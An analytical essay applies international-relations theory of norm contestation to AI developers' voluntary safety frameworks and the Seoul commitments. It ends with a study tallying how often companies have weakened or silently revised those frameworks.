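# Norm Contestation and the Erosion of AI Developers' Safety Commitments

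## The safety commitments and the norm they express

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have publicly promised to test those models for dangerous abilities and to hold back when their safeguards fall short. Most of these promises are voluntary. A company can revise its promise, read it narrowly or drop it, and critics can reject the idea behind it. Scholars of international relations use the term "norm contestation" for such challenges, in words or conduct, to a shared standard of behaviour. They developed the concept to study governments, but it also helps determine whether AI companies' safety commitments are eroding, holding up or giving way to a different standard.

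A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the current limit of AI capability. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the widest of the early pledges, cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based international body, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. The group of frontier developers therefore changes over time, and companies that fall behind drop out of it.

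### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides the contents into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance (roughly, who inside the company decides and who checks). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the logic as "if-then": if a model has a certain dangerous ability, then the developer needs certain protections in place before going further.

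The first such policy was the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. For biological weapons, this meant that the model might produce some information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model would cross the capability threshold, at level 3, once access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what an attacker could do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

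To find out whether a model had crossed that line, Anthropic would run evaluations, or tests for the dangerous ability, every three months and each time the model's effective compute (the computing power spent on training, adjusted for improvements in training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set a warning threshold low enough that a model just below it would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Such a model could have at most four times as much by the next test, so that test should flag it before it crossed the line. This only works if the tests reveal everything a model can do, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on that.

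If a model reached the warning threshold, Anthropic needed two sets of safeguards. The first protected the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, well enough that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. The second governed release and included automated detection of misuse and a long test in which world-class experts tried to get help with weapons from the model while its protections were on. Anthropic could release the model only if the experts failed.

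If the security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had not, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a rival's dangerous model did not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. The industry never settled whether rivals' models should affect how much risk a developer may accept. The Frontier Model Forum describes two options. A developer can measure risk against a fixed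 historical baseline, which could handicap a careful company whose rivals are careless. It can also use a marginal baseline and count only the risk its model adds to what is already out there, though this could let the accepted level of risk rise gradually.

### From the White House pledges to twelve frameworks

The pledges grew stricter over about ten months. In July 2023 several companies agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to red-team major new models, which means having people attack the systems to find failures. The tests would cover biological and cyber risks and the capacity to self-replicate, among other things. The companies also promised to publish reports on what each model could and could not do, and to guard unreleased weights. None of the eight commitments covers what a company should do if the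 red team finds something alarming. The companies meant the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

Anthropic filled the gap that September with its responsible scaling policy. It credited the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, the research nonprofit now called METR. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

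OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would grade each model's risk, with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could keep developing a model that still scored "high" with safeguards but could not release it, and would stop work on one that still scored "critical". OpenAI, too, encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar.

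Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to assess severe risks across a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also agreed not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring a risk below the threshold. They could still change their approach if they published the changes and their reasons. Four more companies signed later.

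When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) came out that August, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies. The other developers published theirs close to the Paris summit deadline. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote at the summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. By March 2025 METR (2025) counted twelve developers, adding Naver, Cohere, Magic and Nvidia, and the December edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same twelve. The policies have kept changing, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by the time of METR's *Published company policies*, an index of the frameworks.

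Eight of the twenty signatories had still not published the promised framework in late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Mistral, Inflection and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute as missing. IBM and Samsung are less clear-cut cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

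### The norm in three parts

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the starting point for much later work on norms, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Here the identity is "frontier developer", and the commitments express roughly the standard that such a developer should assess its models for severe risks, disclose its methods and findings, and refrain from training or releasing a model when its safeguards are inadequate.

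Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating a bundle of standards as if it were one norm. Political scientists do this with sovereignty, they point out, although the rules and practices inside it have varied a good deal over time. The same could happen here, since a company might go on testing its models while it weakens its promise to pause. So it is worth keeping the parts separate:

- **Assess.** The developer looks for severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, against thresholds it has set in advance.
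- **Disclose.** It publishes its method and its results. The Seoul text allows exceptions where publication would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.
- **Hold back.** It does not continue training, or does not release the model, until the safeguards are good enough.

The Seoul signatories had promised restraint in both development and deployment, but support for this was uneven from the start. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain both, and Cohere's contains neither.

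A norm differs from other rules because it carries a sense of "ought". People who share a norm disapprove when someone breaks it, and those who break it feel some need to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which kept using land mines in South Korea but gave reasons for doing so, showing that it recognised an emerging norm against them. By this test, a safety norm existed among AI developers by early 2025. Companies reported on their progress to the Paris summit, and some spoke explicitly of norms. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Amazon's general counsel called the Seoul pledge in many ways the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish "global norms". The test does not establish whether anyone's behaviour has changed, which Finnemore and Sikkink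 deliberately treat as a separate question.

### How far the norm had spread by early 2025

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle for norms. In the first stage, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" with strong ideas about proper conduct try to persuade a critical mass of states, usually by working through an organisation. Henry Dunant, for example, a Swiss banker who had been at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention through it. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point, which rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it. Some states matter more than others, especially those without which the norm would fail in its purpose.

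After the tipping point, the norm cascades: states adopt it quickly, often without domestic pressure, because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers, and think well of themselves. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and then about forty-eight more adopted it in twenty years. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and rarely debate it. Professional training and habit help to entrench it.

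A norm may not complete the cycle, and the model explains little about what happens when one moves backward through it. *Death to Norms* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, remarks that scholars had given far less attention to the death of norms than to their creation.

Finnemore and Sikkink's model is about states, so applying it to companies is an analogy, though they do mention activists who pressured firms directly, as in a campaign against McDonald's over its clamshell containers. The analogy works well for the early history, when METR and Anthropic were the norm entrepreneurs and the summits gave them a platform. Unlike Dunant, who campaigned for rules of war but did not command an army, Anthropic was promoting a norm that would bind itself as well as its competitors.

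Whether the norm had tipped by early 2025 depends on which companies one counts. Three of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had a detailed framework in August 2024, and twelve of twenty had one by the following March, well past a third. But these companies had already volunteered, so they are a sample biased toward adoption. Which companies had published frameworks probably matters more than how many. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one, and a safety norm without them would have had little point. The Chinese developers had not, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had just signed domestic commitments that closely resembled the international ones. The best reading is that a norm cascade was in its early stages, strong among the leading American developers and partial elsewhere.

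None of this shows that any company had internalised the norm. In a cascade, actors join partly for the sake of their standing, and companies that cared mainly about how they looked would probably publish a wave of frameworks in time for a summit deadline. Sincere companies would probably do the same, so the timing doesn't show which they were. Wildeford thought the reputational stakes were real but depended on attention from governments and the public, since a company could withdraw from a commitment with few immediate consequences while its competitors gained by cutting corners. Such attention seems to have been scarce. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post on the pledges, complains that people took almost no notice of what was in the existing policies or whether the companies followed them.

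The texts of the frameworks give a further reason to doubt that companies have internalised the norm. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave them low marks, though they allow that this may be natural in such a young field. They also found, more damagingly, that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Internalisation makes compliance nearly automatic, and it is hard to see how that could happen with a rule that leaves the decision open.

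The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated content, and worst on securing model weights, which protects dangerous models from theft.

The promise to hold back had also required little sacrifice so far. In its progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) repeated its 2023 rule that it would release only models scoring "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Its o1-preview model had reached "medium" for biological risk, as METR notes, so the rule did not yet block a release. A harder test would come when a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready and a competitor was about to launch.

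## How norm theory explains challenge, robustness and decline

If a developer's model crossed a safety threshold just as a competitor was about to launch, the developer could defend releasing it by arguing that the tests had overstated the danger, so the threshold did not apply. It could instead argue that no company should have to delay a release while its rivals go ahead with theirs. The model might be released either way, but some political scientists expect the two arguments to affect the norm quite differently.

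*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) describes two camps among earlier researchers, who had mostly asked whether contestation as such is bad for norms. One camp treated every public challenge as damaging. Ryder McKeown, who wrote about American arguments over torture, thought that norms "always lose some salience just in virtue of being publicly challenged", even if their defenders recover most of the lost ground. The other camp, whose best-known member is Antje Wiener, held that people come to accept a norm as their own by arguing about it, provided they have a suitable place to argue. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann objected that neither camp could say when contestation helps and when it harms, and proposed that the effect depends on what people are arguing about.

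### Two types of contestation

In applicatory contestation, people accept a norm but disagree about how it applies. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, list the typical questions: whether the norm covers a given situation, what it requires there, and what its terms mean. For example, a developer might dispute whether a test measures knowledge of bioweapons. In validity contestation, people question whether the norm should govern such situations at all, as when a developer says that companies should not be the ones to limit their own models.

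Disputes over how to apply a norm can help it, because nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case and each settled dispute clarifies what counts as a violation. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give an example from the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine the United Nations adopted in 2005. It holds that states must protect their populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states should step in when a government massively fails to do so. After a cyclone hit Myanmar and its military rulers refused foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, called for other states to invoke the doctrine. They declined, and the dispute clarified that the doctrine does not generally cover natural disasters, without anyone having to question the responsibility itself.

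Validity contestation is more dangerous because it weakens people's shared belief that they ought to follow the norm, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider the main source of a norm's force, with enforcement secondary. A violation need not hurt the norm if others still call it a violation, and their condemnation may even strengthen it. But once enough people doubt that they ought to follow the norm, they stop condemning violations, and violations become more common. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann therefore call a norm stable as long as the people it addresses still describe non-compliance as non-compliance and compliance stays fairly high.

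They also expect more applicatory contestation of vague norms than of precise ones, and of duties to do something than of duties to refrain. If this carries over to AI, the duty to assess models should provoke constant argument about methods, which alone would be no cause for alarm. The duty to hold back is closer to a prohibition, so arguments about it should be rarer and more worrying. This is only a rough guide, since the thresholds that trigger the duty to hold back are often vague.

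### Six disputes over international norms

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, tested the distinction on six norms. *The Link between Contestation and Norm Robustness*, a notice from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, lists four contemporary cases: the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect, the moratorium on commercial whaling, and the duty to prosecute grave international crimes. The two historical cases are the transatlantic slave trade and privateering (governments licensing private ships to attack enemy vessels).

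To study disputes over the torture ban and the duty to prosecute, Lesch and colleagues collected statements from newspapers, diplomatic records and debates in international organisations, and sorted them using rules written for each norm. A government contests the torture ban's application if it denies that a practice amounts to torture, and contests the ban's validity if it wants an exception for wartime, because the ban is absolute. For the duty to prosecute, complaints about double standards count as applicatory contestation, while putting peace or national sovereignty ahead of prosecution counts as validity contestation. The researchers then traced, step by step, how both disputes developed.

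Across the cases, norms tended to weaken when challengers disputed their core claims, and to stay robust when challengers disputed only their application. Zimmermann and colleagues add that norms stay robust only if this applicatory contestation does not become permanent. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann explained in 2013 that if people can never settle what a norm requires, they can hardly recognise a violation, let alone criticise it. If a developer reopened the meaning of its capability threshold at every release, outsiders would have very little basis for holding it to account.

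Challengers moved from one type of contestation to the other for different reasons in different periods. In the contemporary cases, the move depended on whether they thought international institutions treated them fairly. The duty to prosecute shows how this can happen. The International Criminal Court (ICC) takes over that duty when states are unable or unwilling to act. African governments had helped to found the court and raised few objections until it pursued sitting leaders. In 2008 its prosecutor sought the arrest of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, and opened an investigation into election violence in Kenya that would target senior politicians.

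At first the African Union used official channels. It asked the UN Security Council, which can suspend the court's investigations for twelve months at a time, to suspend the Sudan case, arguing that it was undermining efforts to make peace in Darfur. The council took note of the request but did not grant it. Kenya and the African Union later proposed letting the UN General Assembly grant such requests when the council did nothing, but failed to win a majority. Complaints about procedure grew into accusations that the court was a colonial instrument for hunting Africans. The African Union told its members not to cooperate in arresting al-Bashir, who went on to travel abroad more than 75 times. In 2016 the African Union called on its members to withdraw from the court, but only Burundi did.

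The American challenge to the torture ban took a different course. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, government lawyers wrote memos that kept the ban's wording but drastically narrowed its scope. They limited torture to pain as severe as that of organ failure or death, and said the law did not cover some detainees and territories. In 2006 American officials defended much the same position before the Committee against Torture, a UN expert body that reviews every member state on equal terms. The committee rejected their arguments. The United States disputed the committee's authority but kept taking part, and by 2008 its challenge had almost disappeared.

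Lesch and colleagues argue that the committee's equal treatment of states helped to contain the dispute, whereas the unresponsive hierarchy around the ICC made the dispute there worse. This is plausible, but two cases can't establish it, and they say the argument needs further testing. The cases also differed in other ways that might explain the outcomes. America's allies had objected to its interrogation methods, and officials at home increasingly doubted that the methods worked. The United States challenged the ban more or less alone, while African states could organise through a regional body.

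Whaling gives the fairness explanation some further support. Governments that backed the 1982 moratorium justified it as a temporary measure while scientists worked out how many whales were left. When scientists later found that some populations were not endangered, anti-whaling states blocked or delayed any change. The United States also threatened Japan, Norway and Iceland with sanctions, and campaigners attacked their ships. Changing the rules required a three-quarters majority, which neither side had, and there was no neutral body to settle disputes. By the 1990s the argument was shifting from exemptions to whether the ban was justified at all.

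In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead, likely because few international institutions existed at the time that they could have seen as unfair. But power still matters in modern disputes. Lesch and colleagues note that powerful actors may attack a norm's validity from the start, since they have less to fear from shaming or sanctions and more hope of changing the norm.

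### Measuring robustness

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2018) replaced "validity" with "robustness" in the subtitle when they published *Things We Lost in the Fire* as a journal article. Robustness is broader because it covers what people do as well as what they accept. The 2023 study uses four indicators of robustness, which Stimmer (2025) sets out in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*.

Concordance is acceptance of the norm in discussions and treaties. For AI developers, the Seoul commitments would be evidence of it. Third-party reactions are what others do when someone violates the norm, and the relevant third parties would include governments, rival companies, customers and a developer's own staff. Compliance is whether behaviour consistently matches the norm, which for developers would mean running the promised tests and acting on the results. Implementation is whether the norm has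 entered legal and policy documents, and a published safety framework would be evidence of it.

The indicators can point in opposite directions. By 2013 concordance on the whaling ban was weak, since a large bloc of states now openly rejected it. Yet Norway and Iceland took only 516 minke whales between them under their objections in 2012, and demand for whale meat was falling. The catch alone would not have shown how far support for the ban had fallen. In the torture case, official statements were more consistent with the norm than conduct was. President George W. Bush repeatedly said that the United States did not torture, while the Central Intelligence Agency subjected 39 detainees to what it called enhanced interrogation.

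Scholars have not agreed on a single measure of norm strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reviews approaches based on a norm's legal character, compliance, implementation and concordance, and finds that they have often led to competing conclusions. Anyone who calls a norm strong or dying should therefore say which indicator they are using. It also helps to ask how much actors gave up by complying. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann note that whaling no longer mattered much economically to the states that still did it, so the modest catch may be weak evidence of how the ban would have fared against a profitable industry.

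### How norms decline, and why many survive

In McKeown's account, norm regression starts when revisionists argue openly against a settled norm and bring on a crisis of legitimacy. Rosert and Schirmbeck similarly expected challengers in public debate to set off domino effects. In Panke and Petersohn's account, decline starts instead when actors break a norm, nobody punishes them, and violations multiply. The norm has disappeared once people no longer describe the new practice as a violation. Their example is the norm against using mercenaries, which they regard as having already disappeared.

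Deitelhoff and Zimmermann criticise these accounts for not explaining why some challengers succeed and others fail. They also think the link between public argument and actual violations needs more explanation, and the whaling case supports this second criticism. States attacked the validity of the whaling ban and criticised violations less, but by 2013 the spiral of non-compliance that Panke and Petersohn would have predicted had not appeared.

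A challenge from the most powerful state in the world is a hard test for any norm, so McKeown had reason to worry about the torture ban. But few other governments copied the American arguments, and President Barack Obama's administration later withdrew the memos. Percy and Sandholtz's explanation, as Stimmer reports it, is that norms form part of wider structures, so challengers rarely undermine one completely. They argue that a norm dies only when the area of social life it belongs to disappears. Treaties, national laws and decades of human rights practice supported the torture ban.

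This is less reassuring for the AI safety norm, which is young and largely voluntary and has far less supporting it. A norm can also survive in name after it has stopped influencing anyone's decisions. Lesch and colleagues warn that challengers can gradually hollow out a norm by arguing about how it applies, while still professing it.

Sometimes one norm replaces another, and whaling provides examples of both a successful and a failed attempt. The international whaling convention originally aimed to conserve whale stocks so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. From the 1970s, environmental campaigners instead promoted protecting whales as a species, and the moratorium followed. Later, pro-whaling states promoted the sustainable use of all natural resources. Nordic governments founded an organisation on that principle, but it never became a serious rival to the International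 Whaling Commission.

Validity contestation can damage the old norm and, according to *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch, 2017), often also creates a sense of obligation towards an alternative. A company would be proposing a replacement norm if it argued that developers have a duty to release powerful models quickly so that everyone can benefit, but not if it only complained about the cost of testing. The same work describes an opposite effect, in which an attack on a norm provokes such a strong reaction that the norm ends up with more support than before, so it matters a great deal whether anyone answers a challenge.

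### Four ways a dispute can end

Stimmer focuses more on what the parties agree on after a challenge than on the type of challenge. She divides an argument about a norm into two parts. The "frame" is the justification, such as "torture is prohibited". The "claim" is the action that supposedly follows, such as "this state should stop waterboarding". The parties can agree on both, one or neither.

| Ending | Frame | Claim | Example | How long it tends to last |
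|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clarification | Agreed | Agreed | After 11 September 2001, most states accepted that self-defence covered action against a state that willingly harboured the attackers, and accepted intervention in Afghanistan | Fairly stable |
| Norm recognition | Agreed | Disputed | The Security Council and the European Court of Justice accepted that terror suspects on a sanctions list have due process rights, but differed over whether an ombudsperson or a court should review their cases | Fairly stable, unless a disputed action plainly contradicts the norm |
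| Norm neglect | Disputed | Agreed | In 2011 the Security Council authorised a no-fly zone over Libya, though its members disagreed about whether the responsibility to protect was the reason | Unstable |
| Norm impasse | Disputed | Disputed | The United States and Russia disagree about whether Kosovo is a state and about which principle decides it | Either very long or short |

Stimmer argues that agreeing on a reason strengthens a norm more than agreeing on an action, because a shared reason lets people know what to expect next time. China and Russia let the Libya resolution pass without accepting the responsibility to protect as its basis, so they could treat Libya as a special case, and Russia could later resist action over Syria. Similarly, if one AI company delayed a model because its safeguards were not ready and another did so because it lacked computing power, the delays would look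 alike but be weak evidence of a shared norm.

The effect also depends on where the parties started. Norm recognition is progress after an impasse, but a step back if they had already agreed on both the frame and the claim. A norm can also narrow without weakening. Panke and Petersohn treat a loss of scope as weakening, since the norm then covers fewer situations. Stimmer replies that more actors may accept a narrower norm, and that this can make up for the lost scope unless the narrowing destroys the norm's core. On Stimmer's view, a safety framework that dropped a minor risk category and won over several new companies might leave the norm stronger.

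Stimmer also identifies disputes that are mainly about facts, a distinction that is useful for AI. When the United States bombed Syrian forces in 2017 after a chemical attack, Russia questioned whether the Syrian government had carried out the attack, but did not defend chemical weapons. Such a dispute harms the norm less, since the parties might agree on what to do if they agreed on what had happened. A company that disputes whether its model can help someone make a weapon is in a similar position.

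The other distinction is between open and hidden exceptions. When the United States recognised Kosovo, its ambassador insisted that the case was unique and set no precedent, while Russia answered that there was nothing special about it. A government that openly asks for a one-time exception at least acknowledges the rule. If it hides its conduct behind a vague statement of support, others may notice the mismatch and say nothing, which in Stimmer's view weakens the earlier consensus.

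### Where the two types blur

Stimmer's main objection to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction between validity and application contestation is that it depends on knowing what a norm's core is. She notes that they and their collaborators concede the difference can be "muddy" in practice. Many disputes will look like validity contestation if a researcher defines the core broadly, but like application contestation if the researcher defines it narrowly.

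The HIV drugs dispute shows that applicatory and validity contestation can be hard to tell apart. Brazil and others wanted room to produce or import cheaper versions of patented medicines. In 2017 Zimmermann and colleagues treated this as mainly applicatory contestation, because most challengers wanted a wider exemption for health emergencies and did not deny that patents were valid. Seven years later the same three scholars, in *Contestation from within*, cited the dispute as validity contestation that led to policy change. Both descriptions could be right, since different challengers may have been making different arguments. But even the scholars who developed the distinction have classified this dispute both ways, so other cases may not fit neatly into one category either.

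A challenge to a norm's validity can also be disguised as a dispute about how the norm applies. The torture memos read like legal interpretation, and anyone judging by their vocabulary alone would have classified them as applicatory contestation. Lesch and colleagues looked at what would follow if people accepted the memos' arguments. An absolute ban that stops applying in an emergency is no longer absolute, so they concluded that the memos challenged the validity of the ban on torture.

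The 2023 study addresses the problem by fixing the core in advance, defining it as what the norm's addressees understood its central claims to be when they adopted the norm. Stimmer thinks this treats the norm as static, although people keep working out its meaning for as long as they use it. She would define the core as whatever people have consistently agreed on in earlier applications, and would track agreement on frames and claims instead of deciding who has attacked the core.

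Her approach leaves less to the researcher's judgement, but a researcher still has to decide how to describe each argument. She suggests that, in disputes over particular cases, validity contestation roughly corresponds to disagreement over the frame, and applicatory contestation to disagreement over the claim. But her frame disagreements include disputes about what a norm's terms mean, such as what counts as an "armed attack", and Lesch and colleagues would call those disputes applicatory.

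For AI developers, the fixed starting point seems better, at least as a default. A developer can rewrite its own framework, whereas a state usually can't settle the meaning of a treaty by itself. If the core were whatever developers most recently agreed on, a series of joint retreats would never count as weakening. The Seoul text of 2024 is a reasonable baseline because many companies signed it, it predates many of the disputes, and no single company can revise it.

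### From states to AI developers

The biggest difference between the two settings is that a developer can amend its commitments alone, though states can sometimes do something similar. Norway lodged an objection to the whaling moratorium and never withdrew it. Iceland left the whaling commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with an objection of its own. But the moratorium remained in place, so everyone could see that Norway and Iceland were departing from it.

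When a developer changes its framework, the new rule replaces the old one, so a single revision can both apply an existing rule and create a new one. Suppose that a company's model comes close to a threshold and the company redefines the threshold so that it is harder to reach, explaining that it has learned more about the risk. That explanation is about how to apply the rule, but the new definition also governs every later model, and the company will have complied with its own policy throughout. Compliance is therefore a weaker indicator for developers than for states, unless someone also compares the new policy with the old one and with the Seoul text. The Seoul text allows developers to amend their frameworks, so an amendment is not in itself a breach.

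There are also few developers, so Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third would be only four of the twelve companies with frameworks in 2025. With so few companies, percentages mean little, and one leading company's decision could change how far its rivals think they can hold back, because a developer that holds back loses sales and perhaps its lead.

Most voluntary frameworks also lack a body like the Committee against Torture, which can hear a dispute and state publicly what the norm requires. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann name the lack of such a body as one reason the whaling dispute escalated, so by their reasoning its absence here is a warning sign. Without such a body, arguments about thresholds could go on indefinitely.

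The fairness explanation transfers less easily to AI developers. A developer that dislikes its own framework has no unresponsive institution to resent, and it has little need to attack the norm openly because it can amend the framework. Developers' challenges to their own promises are therefore likely to be mostly applicatory. Open attacks on the norm's validity seem more likely to come from people who never accepted it, or in response to laws that companies can't rewrite. The historical finding about power may be more useful, because it doesn't depend on an institution with authority over the parties. These predictions are based on a handful of cases about states, and developers may well behave differently.

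### Classifying a challenge

Four questions cover most of what distinguishes the types. They draw on the coding rules for the international cases, adjusted for companies that write their own rules.

1. What is in dispute? It may be a fact (what the model can do), the application of a rule (whether the threshold covers this model), or the core claim (that developers should assess, disclose and hold back). Purely factual disputes need a separate label, since they touch the norm least.
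2. What reason does the challenger give? "This test was flawed" and "a different safeguard works just as well" are reasons that accept the norm's purpose, and point to applicatory contestation. If the challenger ranks some other goal, such as speed or national advantage, above safety as a general matter, that points to validity contestation.
3. Does the challenger still affirm the core claim, and would the proposal leave it with any force? A company could praise restraint and set a threshold that no model would ever reach. For this question, the right comparison is with the Seoul text as well as the company's previous policy.
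4. Is the exception temporary? An exception for one model, with a stated reason and an end date, leaves the rule in place. An exception that a company can invoke whenever it likes has become the rule.

Norms differ in how many exceptions they allow. The torture ban allows none, so even a brief emergency exception contradicts it. But Anthropic's original policy had an emergency clause, and a company that relied on such a clause in good faith would not be rejecting the norm.

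A single revision can contain several kinds of change. A company might tighten its testing, reinterpret one threshold and abandon a promise to pause on the same day, and an overall verdict would hide these differences. Judging each change only on its own can also mislead, because a series of small changes may each be a defensible way to apply a duty but together remove it. It therefore makes sense to classify each change separately and then compare the whole framework with its earliest version.

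The procedure analyzes public arguments, so it can't show whether a company believes its own reasons, and it is of little use when a company changes a policy without explanation. It also can't predict what will happen to the norm. The American attack on the torture ban failed even though it challenged the ban's validity, and an endless series of modest disputes over how a norm applies could do more harm than an attack on its validity that everyone rejects.

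## What changes when developers revise their safety frameworks

According to METR, all twelve published safety frameworks include a policy for updating them, so revisions are expected. Their effect on the norm depends on whether companies have strengthened or weakened their commitments and how much of the change they disclosed, because people can't object to a weakening they haven't noticed.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver) had published at least two labelled versions. They had made nineteen revisions in total, and Zhu traced twelve of those revisions commitment by commitment.

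### How the study traced commitments

In the study, a commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". For each revision, Zhu looked for the later counterpart of every commitment in the earlier version, then searched the later version for new commitments. This produced 710 entries, about 536 of them commitments from an earlier version.

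Zhu sorted the entries into nine categories. Six concern evidence about risk:

- what the company will evaluate
- when it must do so, and what result crosses a threshold
- how it will test
- whether outsiders take part
- what it will publish
- what a given result obliges it to do

The other three evidence categories are governance, security and mitigation. The duty to hold back falls mostly under the last of the six, and the duties to assess and disclose are spread over the other five.

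A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the company binds itself, what it discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength does not count. Zhu ranked "must" and "will" as strongest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Dropping an item from a list that follows "including" is material because the list defines what the duty covers, but dropping one that follows "for example" is not.

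Zhu then classified each earlier commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated, and each new one as added. A relocated commitment survived only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. When a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

### Why the share of weakenings depends on the count

The table gives Zhu's counts, with removed and relocated commitments included under "weakened". The last two columns show how much of the change each company left out of its own description of the revision.

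| Revision | Earlier commitments | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
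| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, first to second draft (February 2025) | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no account | no account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account | no account |
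| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no account | no account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account | no account |

Zhu reports 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The rows of the table sum to 307 because the study lists 24 such changes for DeepMind's 2025 revision in one table and 23 in another. The share is 75% either way. Excluding changes that moved in both directions lowers the share to 70%.

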